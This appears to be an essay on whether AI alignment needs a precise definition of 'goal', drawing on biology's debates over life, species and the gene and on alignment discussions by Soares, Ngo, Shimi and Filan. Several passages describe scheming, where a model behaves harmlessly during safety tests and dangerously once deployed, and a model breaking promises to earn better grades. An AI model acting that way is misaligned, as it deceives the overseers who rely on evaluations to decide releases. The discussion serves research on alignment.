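# Differences between biological concepts and the concept of a goal in AI alignment

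## What is the argument from biology about defining goals?

The argument from biology is that AI safety research can advance without agreement on what a goal is, because biology has advanced even though biologists have never agreed on what life, a species or a gene is. A virologist, for instance, can sequence a virus's genome, find the protein that lets it into a cell and test a vaccine without deciding whether the virus is alive, and the answer would not change any of this work. A researcher who must approve a newly trained AI model for release may be in a worse position, because a model with a goal of its own could behave differently after testing. A literature review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), describes this possibility as scheming, in which the model acts harmlessly to pass its safety tests and dangerously once it is in use. Good test results are then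 weak evidence of safety, and the researcher may have to ask whether the model has a goal at all.

### Goals, definitions and confusion

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, define AI alignment as the technical problem of working out how to design, train, inspect and test highly capable AI systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. People describe systems as having goals because a goal is often the shortest explanation of what a system does. Such an explanation works well for a chess program, passably for a thermostat and hardly at all for a rock. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's goal explains or predicts its behaviour. Like most matters of degree, it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word "goal" applies.

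A precise definition of a goal would state conditions that determine, for any system, whether it has one. An operational definition is much less demanding. It gives a criterion and a way to test for it that work well enough for a given task, with known exceptions. For example, microbiologists count a bacterium as alive if it grows into a colony on a plate. They know that some living cells never do, but the rule still works for many purposes. Someone testing a language model could similarly say that it has the goal of pleasing its grader if its answers shift whenever the tester changes what the grader rewards, though this rule would miss a model that hid the shift.

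Whether such a rule is good enough depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search, a training process or an agent selects for high scores on some measure. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, Nate Soares (2018) held that stronger optimisation requires more precision from the people who direct it. Evolution selected strongly for genomes that spread, but those genomes came to code for brains that pursue things merely correlated with spreading, and humans eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control. Soares feared that AI developers could likewise select for one thing and end up with a system that optimises internally for another. He conceded to the other side that nobody needs coherent concepts of optimisation to arrive at general intelligence,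 since evolution produced it without any model of the process. That concession applies to building a capable system but not to controlling what the system aims at, where evolution's record is poor.

Soares's remedy is deconfusion, research that makes it possible to reason about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", before anyone builds on it. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer either. Later mathematicians worked out the concepts that resolve the puzzle, and Soares had learned them by twenty. He reported that he was still confused about AI. He thought nobody needs to worry that a Go program will take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, because it reasons about a board and not about the world. But he could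 not say what reasoning about the world is, or why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits should count as being about the world when a chessboard does not.

Deconfusion does not have to end in a definition. Rice and Manheim set out a simple case for it, in which even an imprecise theory may be good enough if it leaves researchers much less confused than they are now. They distinguish this from two more ambitious hopes. Some researchers want to build one trustworthy agent from the ground up, so they need a theory that lets them understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how a system they choose will act. Others want to analyse any system that anyone trains, by whatever methods, so they need a theory that does this for every AI system. A precise definition of a goal fits this second hope, because it has to settle all cases. The researcher with a release to approve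 is also closer to the second position, because she did not get to choose a model that she understands.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument from biology runs as follows.

1. Biology has made great progress for more than a century.
2. In that time biologists had no agreed precise definition of life, species or the gene, and worked with operational definitions.
3. The concept of a goal plays a part in alignment like the part that those concepts play in biology.
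4. If one field could progress without precise definitions of its central concepts, so can another field whose central concepts play a like part.

Therefore alignment can progress without a precise definition of a goal.

This is an argument by analogy, and it depends mostly on the claim that goals are to alignment what life, species and genes are to biology. Somebody who accepts the whole history of biology can still reject that claim. The conclusion is only that alignment *can* progress, and that progress could still be too slow or stop short of what a safe system requires. The argument also doesn't count against deconfusion. Rice and Manheim's list of topics on which people went from total confusion to a coherent theory includes how humans and animals came to exist, so biology provides an example of deconfusion that happened without first settling the definition of species.

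### Momentum and fitness

The comparison with biology took its clearest form in the alignment debate in September 2018, when the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, records that he meant a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum equals mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but biologists cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo argued that this is because the function is so complicated that stating it would require describing the organism's whole phenotype, genotype and environment, not because of a gap in present knowledge. He expected intelligence to be similarly complicated, so he doubted the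 value of agent foundations, the research programme that tries to formalise fuzzy concepts such as agency and optimisation.

Ngo was writing about intelligence in general, but he applied the point to goals. People predict one another quite well by treating each other as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. Applying that model to a far more intelligent agent might be like using Newtonian physics in place of relativity, which works well in most cases and badly in extreme ones. Or it might be like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space.

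Several people replied that he had picked the wrong example. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, answered that fitness is perfectly definable in terms of descendants, as the expected number that an organism or a gene will have. "Descendant" is less clear-cut than "momentum" but quite precise under normal conditions. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, agreed that fitness can be treated mathematically, but said the models are somewhat fake because they tend to assume cleanly separated generations and perfectly mixed breeding. He expected a theory of agency to be about as mathematical as that. He suggested that the bystander effect, a finding of social psychology, would have been a better contrast with momentum.

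Another participant mentioned the Price equation, and it helps to show why the two sides were partly talking past each other. If offspring inherit a trait z unchanged, the equation gives the change in the trait's average over one generation as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of offspring each individual has and w̄ is the mean of w. Suppose that half of a population has the trait (z = 1) and leaves three offspring each, while the other half lacks it (z = 0) and leaves one each. Then w̄ is 2, the covariance is 0.5, and the share with the trait rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. The calculation is exact. But it takes w as given and is silent on why the trait is worth two extra offspring, which was the thing Ngo said nobody could write down. Kosoy and Demski were right that there is a mathematics *with* fitness in it, and Ngo was right that there is no simple formula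 *for* fitness. The analogous position for alignment would be a good theory of what follows from a system's having a goal, together with no general way to read the goal off the system's parts. For a researcher who must decide about one particular model, the missing half is the half that matters.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher sceptical of MIRI's programme, objected that engineers have done little with the mathematics of fitness even where it exists. Satellite navigation would fail without relativity, but Shah struggled to name anything comparable that depended on a mathematical understanding of what makes organisms fit. Ben Pace replied that the theory of natural selection had surely revolutionised medicine. Shah agreed that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, had probably been very influential, but maintained the narrower claim about the fitness of particular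 organisms. Demski thought the theory had few uses mainly because evolution is slow, and said it would become very relevant to people who sent out ships to seed nearby planets with life over geological time.

The example of antibiotics changed Shah's view somewhat. Doctors warn against using antibiotics needlessly because bacteria evolve resistance. Shah thought doctors would have discovered this without evolutionary theory, but later and after more deaths. Shah concluded that an imprecise theory can still help where people must get everything right the first time. That is a large concession in a debate about AI, though Shah remained unconvinced that MIRI's strategy was the right one.

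Shah's complaint rested on a general view of what imprecise theories can support. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can ignore the underlying machine code because the abstraction almost never leaks, so people can build further layers of abstraction on top, up to a search engine. Looser theories support conclusions one step away but not further. Issa Rice's wiki states the argument in three premises: it is very hard to use relatively imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them; real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above the mathematical theories of rationality that MIRI studies; and those theories will always be relatively imprecise. Shah held this view with weak confidence. Rice guessed that Demski would deny that the theories must stay imprecise, while Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky would deny that imprecise theories are so limited.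 Shah's reasoning counts against waiting for a formal theory of goals, but it counts equally against building many layers of safety claims on a rough one.

In reply to Demski, Ngo restated his position that one can understand how a thing functions without understanding its nature. For example, people worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related in a circuit before they knew that electricity is a flow of electrons. He agreed that, in the long run, understanding how a thing functions really well also requires understanding its nature. But he still had doubts about extremes. "Fitter than" makes sense but "perfectly fit" may not, and he suspected that "perfectly rational" has the same problem.

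Ngo later wrote, in the discussion of Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025), that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had once criticised. By contrast, MIRI moved away from agent foundations because, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would yield significant results in time. That concern about timing leaves open whether goals have a good definition.

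### Four differences and six assumptions

Even if goals are as hard to define as fitness or life, the difficulty might matter more in alignment than in biology, for four reasons. First, alignment may need worst-case guarantees that a property holds in every case within stated limits, whereas biologists can mostly work with what usually holds. People who want such guarantees often want what John Wentworth calls a true name, a formulation of a concept that survives strong optimisation against it. Second, training, a designer or an AI system itself can produce systems that fall on the boundary of a concept. Third, mistakes about an AI system's goals may be irrecoverable, meaning that their consequences prevent the people who made them from correcting them. Fourth, people build AI systems, whereas biologists study organisms that already exist.

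Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a related list of six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing and that alignment undermines. For each assumption, Shimi found another field where it also fails.

| Assumption | Why alignment undermines it | Where else it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: the problem's parameters have limits that one can estimate | Nobody knows a useful limit on how strongly an AI system could optimise the world | Distributed computing, where a message may take any length of time |
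| Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself | In 2022 the strongly optimising systems at issue did not exist | Evolutionary biology, geology, archaeology |
| Iteration: one can safely try, fail and try again | One failure with a strong optimiser could be a catastrophe | Prevention of nuclear war, climate science |
| Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | Strong optimisation makes improbable states of the world probable | Social science, financial markets |
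| Closedness: one can study the thing in isolation | A strong optimiser would exploit whatever the model leaves out | Computer security, where attackers read secrets from a chip's power use |
| Predictable reaction ("Newtonian"): an intervention has straightforward effects | An optimiser finds another route to the same result | Social science, cancer research |

The two lists partly overlap. The demand for worst-case guarantees draws on the failure of boundedness, closedness and relaxed ergodicity together. If optimisation has no known limit, can use anything, and makes rare situations common, then good behaviour in ordinary situations gives little assurance. Relaxed ergodicity also bears on borderline cases, since systems near a concept's edge may be rare until something selects for them. Predictable reaction bears on them too, since a system under pressure may respond to a rule by evading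 it. Irrecoverable mistakes are the failure of iteration. The difference between built and found has no counterpart among the six. Direct access comes closest, and alignment may have the advantage there, because developers can copy, open up and retrain their models, and the models they can now experiment on are far more capable than those of 2022.

Two entries in the last column are parts of biology. Evolutionary biologists cannot rerun the past, and oncologists who block some of a tumour's signalling pathways may find that the cancer adapts and uses the others. A simple contrast between biology and alignment therefore fails, because it assumes that biology has not faced such difficulties.

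Shimi concludes that only the combination is unique to alignment, and adds that the failures make one another worse. Without a bound on optimisation, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be. Because a failed attempt may do so much harm, researchers cannot wait to study the dangerous system once it exists, which would otherwise be the natural answer to a lack of direct access. If he is right, finding a separate biological parallel for each difference would not be enough to support the argument from biology. It would also need a part of biology where several of the differences occur together.

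### What a difference has to show

Most differences between biology and AI alignment don't weaken the analogy between them. For example, organisms contain carbon and AI models run on silicon, but this implies nothing about definitions. To defeat the argument from biology, a difference must meet three conditions.

It must be real. Several claims about alignment are forecasts about systems more powerful than any researchers have examined, and these forecasts can be wrong or hold for only some systems.

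To count against the analogy, a difficulty with the concept of a goal must also have no parallel in biology. If biologists have faced the same difficulty and managed without a precise definition, it supports the analogy. Drug resistance in tumours may be such a parallel, since tumours change in response to treatment.

Finally, the difference must show that alignment needs a definition of goals. Suppose alignment faces optimisation without known bounds. Shimi lists three acceptable responses: solve the problem for any amount of optimisation, find bounds small enough to be useful, or enforce a bound on what the systems can do. The first might well require a precise definition of goals, but the third might need only a good measure of capability, and a developer could enforce such a bound without settling whether the model has goals.

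## What did biologists use in place of agreed definitions?

One premise of the argument from biology is that biologists made progress without agreed precise definitions of life, species or the gene. This is broadly true, but the three concepts have different histories. Most biologists have little use for a definition of life. Researchers who study species use several rival definitions, and geneticists revised their definition of the gene as they learned how heredity works.

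### Life

Nobody knows how many definitions of life there are. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, cite a catalogue of 40 that appeared in 2002 alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life* puts the total at perhaps thousands. In 2011 the geneticist Edward Trifonov compared 123 of them, looked for the words that kept recurring, and boiled them down to self-reproduction with variations. The biochemist Uwe Meierhenrich replied that a computer virus does that too and is not alive, as Carl Zimmer (2021) reports in *What Is Life?*

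The best-known working definition of life, which came out of a NASA panel in 1992, defines it as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Mules are the usual counterexample. A mule eats, grows and heals, but it is almost always sterile, so it passes on no traits for natural selection to act on. Viruses evolve quickly but can copy themselves only with the machinery of a host cell. Whether they count as self-sustaining depends on what the word means, which the panel left open. The definition could cover mules if it applied to populations rather than individuals, since mules come from horses and donkeys, which do evolve. But then it would no longer settle whether a particular thing is alive.

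Scientists disagree about how much this matters. Radu Popa, the microbiologist who compiled the catalogue, told Zimmer that the situation was intolerable, because people who cannot agree on what life is can neither make it nor find it on Mars. *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life* (Schoenmakers, 2023) quotes two biologists on the other side. Rob Hengeveld, who studied ground beetles, "never felt any need for a definition of life". Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who works on how chemistry gave rise to life, had not seen definitions contribute anything to that subject. Szostak's testimony is worth more here because he studies how nonliving matter became living, while Hengeveld's work never depended on where the line falls, since all beetles are plainly alive.

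Biologists use clear examples for much of what they might have used a definition for. In 2019 researchers at Lund University gave scientists and other scholars a list of things, including people, chickens, bacteria, viruses and snowflakes, and asked which properties each one has, such as order, DNA or metabolism. They then grouped the things statistically by how many properties they shared. Animals with brains formed one group, and plants and free-living bacteria formed another. Red blood cells, which have a metabolism but no DNA, were grouped with other cell-like things that cannot live on their own. Viruses and prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, were much further from the animals. The method reproduces how most people sort these things without any list of required properties. But somebody still has to choose how closely a thing must resemble the clear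 examples to count as alive, and that choice decides the hard cases.

### Species

The concept of species matters more to daily research than the concept of life. *What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?* (Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević, 2017) reports a survey in which 147 of the 176 biologists who answered the question called the species one of biology's basic concepts, though they did not agree on what a species is. Under the biological species concept, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders. Under the phylogenetic concept, it is roughly the smallest distinct branch on the tree of descent. The biological concept is hard to apply to bacteria, because they reproduce by dividing rather than by breeding with one another.

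In their own research, 32% of respondents most often used the biological species concept, 17% used the phylogenetic concept, and 12% used none. About half of the ecologists mostly used the biological concept, but only 2 of the 19 microbiologists did. Four in five respondents said that no single concept fits all of biology, and 52% would not want one, while 33% would. These percentages are rough because the sample wasn't random. The team first tried random sampling but got only seven responses in three weeks, so they asked heads of department to fill in the survey and pass it on to colleagues. Still, only a very skewed sample would produce a four-to-one majority by accident.

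Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, found that two randomly chosen respondents to their survey would most likely disagree about the nature of species. Experience made no difference. People with similar training who studied the same organisms disagreed less, and they are the people most likely to compare results. Biology as a whole can therefore tolerate a disagreement that might cause trouble within one laboratory.

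Part of the disagreement may also come from confusing tests with concepts. Jody Hey's *On the failure of modern species concepts* (2006) traces this confusion to 1942, when the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave concept names to several procedures for identifying species. Later biologists argued about these procedures as if they were rival accounts of what a species is. But two people can use different tests for the same thing, and a test can be useful to someone who has no account of that thing. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2021), in *Species, Concepts of*, doubt that there is a deeper fact to find. They think the rank of species is probably a man-made cut-off that biologists could agree on to communicate, including about conservation and human health.

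When taxonomists name a species, they also designate a type specimen, usually a preserved organism in a museum or herbarium. The name belongs to whatever species that specimen belongs to, so later researchers can redraw the boundaries of the species without losing track of what the name refers to.

### The gene

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever in the egg and sperm determines inherited traits, and deliberately left open what it was made of. This was enough for Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York, who bred fruit flies and counted how often traits that came from the same parent stayed together in the offspring. Yellow bodies and white eyes were separated only about 1% of the time, so the group placed their genes close together on the chromosome. White eyes and miniature wings were separated about a third of the time, so those genes had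 to be further apart. The group used these counts to map genes that nobody had ever seen. In his Nobel lecture in 1934, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments.

Later, it mattered what a gene was. In the 1940s George Beadle and Edward Tatum showed in bread mould that damage to a single gene could disable a single enzyme. After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, biologists came to think of a gene as a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. This was close to a precise definition, and it served well while they worked out the genetic code. Then in 1977 researchers discovered that many genes contain long stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. The cell can often join the remaining pieces in more than one way, so one gene can yield several proteins. Other genes yield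 RNA that functions without being translated into protein, and some genes overlap.

Biologists now use the word "gene" in several ways. A breeder who speaks of a gene for short stems means a heritable difference that shows up in the crop. Someone annotating a genome means a region of DNA with a functional product, and some evolutionary theorists mean any stretch of DNA that persists long enough for selection to act on it. The gene is a poor example of progress without definitions, because geneticists had definitions and used each one until experiments produced results that did not fit it.

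### Why no definition of life has won

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2011) thinks there is a reason researchers have failed to define life. He uses "definition" to mean a set of properties that are each necessary for being alive and together sufficient. Researchers have hoped that such a definition would settle whether borderline things are alive, which features of familiar organisms are essential to life, and what a search for new life should look for. Machery argues that "life" must express either the everyday concept or a scientific one, and that the project of defining it fails in both cases.

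If a definition of life is meant to capture the everyday concept, it has to match people's judgements about what is alive. But psychologists have found little evidence that people use definitions to apply everyday concepts.

- Philosophers have tried for two thousand years to define concepts such as knowledge and justice, and others have tried with ordinary ones such as painting. For nearly every proposal somebody has found a counterexample.
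- If "murder" meant "kill" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process it. In experiments by Jerry Fodor and colleagues in 1980 they did not.
- People recognise typical members of a category faster and more reliably than atypical ones. A definition would treat all members alike.
- The main psychological theories of concepts differ in many ways, but none of them requires a set of necessary properties.

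Someone defending a definition could drop the awkward judgements and write a definition that fits the rest. Machery replies that they would have to drop many judgements, and that there are several ways to choose which, each giving a different definition.

If life is instead a scientific concept, it belongs to several sciences with different purposes. People who study the origin of life want a permissive definition that covers the simplest early systems. People who write self-copying computer programs and hope to show that these are alive need a strict one, because meeting a weak standard would convince nobody. Evolution is a convenient criterion in a laboratory, where researchers can watch for it, but a probe on another planet doesn't have enough time to do so. Machery expects each field to settle its internal disputes as it learns more, but he sees no reason for the fields to agree. Combining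 their definitions doesn't help. Requiring a thing to satisfy all of them may exclude the hard cases, and letting it satisfy any one of them creates another definition that competes with the rest. He concludes that defining life as a scientific concept may be possible but would be pointless.

The first half of this dilemma rests on how everyday concepts work in general, so it should also apply to "goal", and anyone who tests definitions of a goal against intuitions about thermostats and plants can expect similar counterexamples. The second half is an argument against a single definition for everybody. Machery is sympathetic to letting each field use its own, although he adds that this means giving up on *the* definition of life.

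In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of how far experts have converged on a definition of life. They asked researchers with relevant publications to define life, or argue against defining it, in about three sentences. They then sorted 68 answers by hand. About three in ten appealed to self-organisation or other dynamics, and about a quarter to energy and thermodynamics. Another quarter appealed to autonomy, agency or goal-directedness, so some experts define life using the very concept that alignment researchers find hard to define. In 54% of the answers, life was a matter of degree.

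The team then had three language models rate the agreement between every pair of definitions, from −1 for incompatible to 1 for aligned, and averaged 18 ratings for each pair. A clustering algorithm sorted the definitions into eight groups. The two largest, one centred on cognition and autonomy and the other on self-organising physical systems, held 45 of the 68 answers, and Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus there. The evidence for that is weak. They hand-picked the experts, say that the sample represents no particular field, and wrote two of the answers themselves. The number of groups also ranged from seven to eleven depending on which model did the rating, and the ratings from all three models led to the same result on whether two definitions belonged together for only about half of the pairs. The hand count is more informative. If about half of these experts think that life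 comes in degrees, many of them will regard the line drawn by any yes-or-no definition as a convention.

### Water before chemistry

The philosopher Carol Cleland instead attributes the impasse to trying to define life too early. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, compare people who define life today with people who tried to define water before anyone knew about molecules. A seventeenth-century investigator could list water's observable properties, such as being liquid and transparent, quenching thirst and dissolving many things. The alchemists gave most weight to dissolving, so they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, strong water, and a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid *aqua regia*, royal water. Analysing their concept of water, however carefully, would not have shown them that water is H₂O and that the acids are something else. They needed a theory of molecules to discover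 that. Cleland and Chyba conclude that the dispute over definitions cannot end until biologists have a general theory of living systems.

Cleland also thinks that a premature definition does harm, because researchers who look only for what fits it may miss unfamiliar life. A good theory of life is not close, because all known life on Earth appears to share a common ancestor, which in effect gives biologists a single example to generalise from. In the meantime she recommends tentative criteria, which help researchers notice things that resemble life in some respects but not in others. Even a successful theory would not be final, and Cleland (2022), in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*, points out that chemists may one day have to revise the molecular theory of water too.

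Knuuttila and Loettgers find the comparison with water misleading because the alchemists worked from what they could see and taste, whereas present definitions of life draw on thermodynamics, genetics and evolutionary theory. They also complain that Cleland tells researchers to look for a theory instead of a definition, but then doubts that one example of life can support a theory. The philosopher Kelly Smith objects that an experiment settles nothing if the researchers don't know clearly what they are looking for. Tentative criteria partly answer this objection, but they are hard to distinguish from operational definitions, except that Cleland wants researchers to treat them as more provisional.

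Her argument, applied to goals, would suggest that researchers should study how AI systems work and expect the results to change what people mean by a goal. The argument includes no estimate of how long that would take. Chemists did not settle water's formula until the mid-nineteenth century.

### Definitions as research tools

Bich and Green (2016) argue in *Is defining life pointless?* that researchers often use definitions of life to decide what to build or observe. They are replying to Machery and Cleland, who both assume that a definition of life is meant to divide everything into living and non-living. An operational definition, in Bich and Green's sense, combines criteria for life into a theoretical model that researchers can use to make these decisions. Schoenmakers explains that some of these criteria are necessary and others are only "satisficing", meaning sufficient for the purpose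 at hand.

Machery's paper contains a good example, though he uses it to show that scientists adopt definitions without argument. In the 1990s a group of chemists making self-copying molecules adopted NASA's definition of life and inferred that the copying ought to be exponential, because Darwinian selection seems to require it. If two kinds of molecule multiply exponentially at rates k₁ and k₂, where k₁ is larger, the ratio of the first to the second grows as e^((k₁−k₂)t), so the faster kind takes over. But copies tend to stick to the molecules they were copied from, and growth is then proportional only to the square root of the amount present. The ratio then levels off at (k₁/k₂)², and both kinds persist. The definition thus gave the chemists a growth curve to aim for, and they didn't need to decide whether mules are alive to use it.

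Knuuttila and Loettgers distinguish three more uses. In one, a theoretical definition develops an idea about what matters in living things. One group of theorists bases its definition on self-maintaining individuals and excludes viruses, because a virus has no metabolism of its own. The philosophers John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley base theirs on collaboration and include viruses, because a virus takes part in its host's metabolism. The two sides can agree on all the facts about viruses and still disagree about whether to count them as living.

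A transdisciplinary definition helps people from different fields work together. NASA's is one, and its vagueness is useful because a chemist and a geneticist can each connect "self-sustaining" with their own research. A diagnostic definition lists the signs that researchers look for when they cannot examine the thing itself. Astronomers use a loose definition in discussions with colleagues but a specific one when they search telescope data for life on planets around other stars. For that search, they assume only that living things have a metabolism and that metabolism gives off gases. When such a planet passes in front of its star, each gas in its atmosphere absorbs particular wavelengths of the starlight passing through.

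The philosophers Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo object that a collection of useful local definitions can neither separate life from non-life nor unify biology, and they think progress requires both. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without a unified theory and have worked well with chemists and physicists without agreeing on a boundary. This seems historically right, but people who work on the boundary may still need a criterion, and in practice they wrote one.

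### What the precedent supports

Instead of one agreed definition, biologists used local definitions suited to particular tasks, clear examples such as type specimens, and detailed knowledge of mechanisms such as the copying of DNA. Knowledge of mechanisms lets a virologist leave open whether viruses are alive. This record is a good reason to postpone a general definition of a goal, but it doesn't justify vagueness in a particular test. A researcher who must approve an AI model for release can leave open what goals are in general, but if her decision depends on whether the model has a certain goal, she needs to state beforehand which observations would count as evidence for and against that.

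Even an exact criterion can fail in an unfamiliar environment. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers looked for microbial metabolism on Mars. One experiment fed the soil a solution of nutrients labelled with radioactive carbon, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrients. But another instrument found no organic molecules that the scientists could confidently attribute to Mars, and most of the scientists concluded that unfamiliar chemistry in the soil had released the gas. The test worked on Earth because biologists knew what else was in the soil, but nobody knew what else was in the soil on Mars.

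## What is the concept of a goal needed for in alignment?

The Viking scientists needed the concept of life for something that most biologists never attempt, which was to recognise an unknown form of it. How precise a concept must be depends on the job that people give it, and alignment researchers give the concept of a goal four jobs:

- describing and predicting behaviour, as when an engineer says that a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass, and so expects it to edit the code again if they fail
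- measuring how goal-directed a system is, for instance to judge how long it will persist with a task that nobody supervises
- detecting an unwanted goal inside a trained model, which is the problem of the researcher who must approve a release
- specifying the goal that a system should have, so that developers know what to reward in training

Biologists have mostly used their concepts to describe, predict and measure. An ornithologist who knows a bird's species can infer what it probably eats and where it will spend the winter, and a geneticist can measure fitness by counting offspring. Biologists have used their concepts less often for detection, sometimes successfully. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes how, in 1993, a team led by Carl Sagan tentatively concluded that there is life on Earth, using only observations from the Galileo spacecraft's flyby. The team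 had no agreed definition of life, but life had transformed the whole planet and no organism was trying to hide from the spacecraft.

Specification has almost no counterpart in biology. No one trains an organism to satisfy a definition of "species". Dairy farmers do breed cows toward a target, but that target is milk yield, which doesn't depend on which species concept zoologists prefer.

The consequences of a slightly wrong concept of a goal depend on what the concept is used for. Someone who describes a system badly when trying to predict its behaviour makes a bad prediction, notices, and tries another description. Someone who fails to detect an unwanted goal may not find out until the model is in use. If developers specify a goal badly, training will push the model towards the mistake.

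AI research itself began without a definition of intelligence. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the workshop proposal that named the field didn't attempt one. Researchers worked instead on particular capabilities, such as reasoning and the use of language. This worked well, but a hidden goal can't be observed as directly as a win at chess.

The danger from an AI system depends more on which goal it has than on whether it has one. A general definition of a goal would settle only whether it has one, and there is little doubt that an AI agent that books travel and repairs software does. If a model breaks its promises whenever it believes that this will earn a better grade, that is a reason to hold back its release, whether or not the disposition counts as a goal.

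### Three accounts of a goal

Philosophers and alignment researchers have three main accounts of what it is to have a goal. On Daniel Dennett's account, which he called the intentional stance, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict what it does. On another account, a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. On the third, a goal is a represented target, meaning something inside the system that stands for an outcome and causes the system to act to bring it about. The accounts have fairly similar implications for whether thermostats have goals, but not for whether bottle caps or language models do.

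| | Intentional stance | Utility function | Represented target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Weakly: "it wants the room at 20°C" is brief, but a sensor and a switch explain as much | Yes: it keeps the gap between the room and 20°C small | Barely: it holds a setting and compares the temperature with it |
| Bottle cap | No: its being a rigid lid explains everything | Yes, if a system maximises whatever its presence increases | No: nothing in the cap stands for water staying in the bottle |
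| Language model | Yes: often nobody has another practical way to predict it | Yes, but trivially, unless one limits which functions count | A question for experiments |

The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan, who credits it to Abram Demski. Filan criticises definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Far more water stays in a bottle with its cap on than with no cap or a cap with a hole in it, so these definitions count the cap as an optimiser, when in fact it is a piece of plastic that somebody with a goal designed.

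Filan's second case is his liver. Without it he would earn nothing, but it would be wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. A defender of the criterion could dismiss the first case by adding that the simplest description wins, since "rigid object" is simpler than "optimiser". That reply is harder to make about a liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the criterion also excludes some real optimisers. If a pilot is steering for an airport while an autopilot is ready to take over, the plane would arrive without the pilot, but the pilot is still aiming for the airport.

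Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Ideally, someone could then check whether a program is an optimiser without running it, which matters if running it is dangerous. In a later review of the essay, Filan knew of no definition that makes this possible. One reader suggested a behavioural criterion instead, based on how wide a range of circumstances a system produces the same result in. A superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. This seems better than the criterion Filan criticised, but applying it means testing a system in many circumstances, including hostile ones.

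The utility account has a different problem with language models. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that any deterministic system perfectly maximises some function of its own actions. For a language model, one such function assigns 1 to the text the model writes and 0 to all other text. Every deterministic language model maximises a function of this kind, so knowing that a model does so doesn't help us predict what it will write.

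Researchers can investigate whether language models represent targets. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to a goal square. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this is only suggestive evidence that the representation of the goal caused the moves.

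The description "it wants to reach the square" also didn't fit all of the model's behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This could be a distraction or a weak second goal, and the grid experiments don't show which.

### Biologists disagree about goals too

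Biologists disagree about whether organisms have goals, so they cannot give alignment researchers an agreed account of what a goal is. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that people should distinguish organisms that really are agents from organisms that merely act as if they were. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) holds that there is no life without agency. *Mind Everywhere* attributes goals to groups of cells because they can reach the same result by different means, though not in the way that humans do.

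James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist, accepts that organisms evolved to achieve things. But he thinks nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals unless those organisms can report their mental states. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists they criticised, replied that her hypothesis is testable and involves neither consciousness nor anything beyond physical processes.

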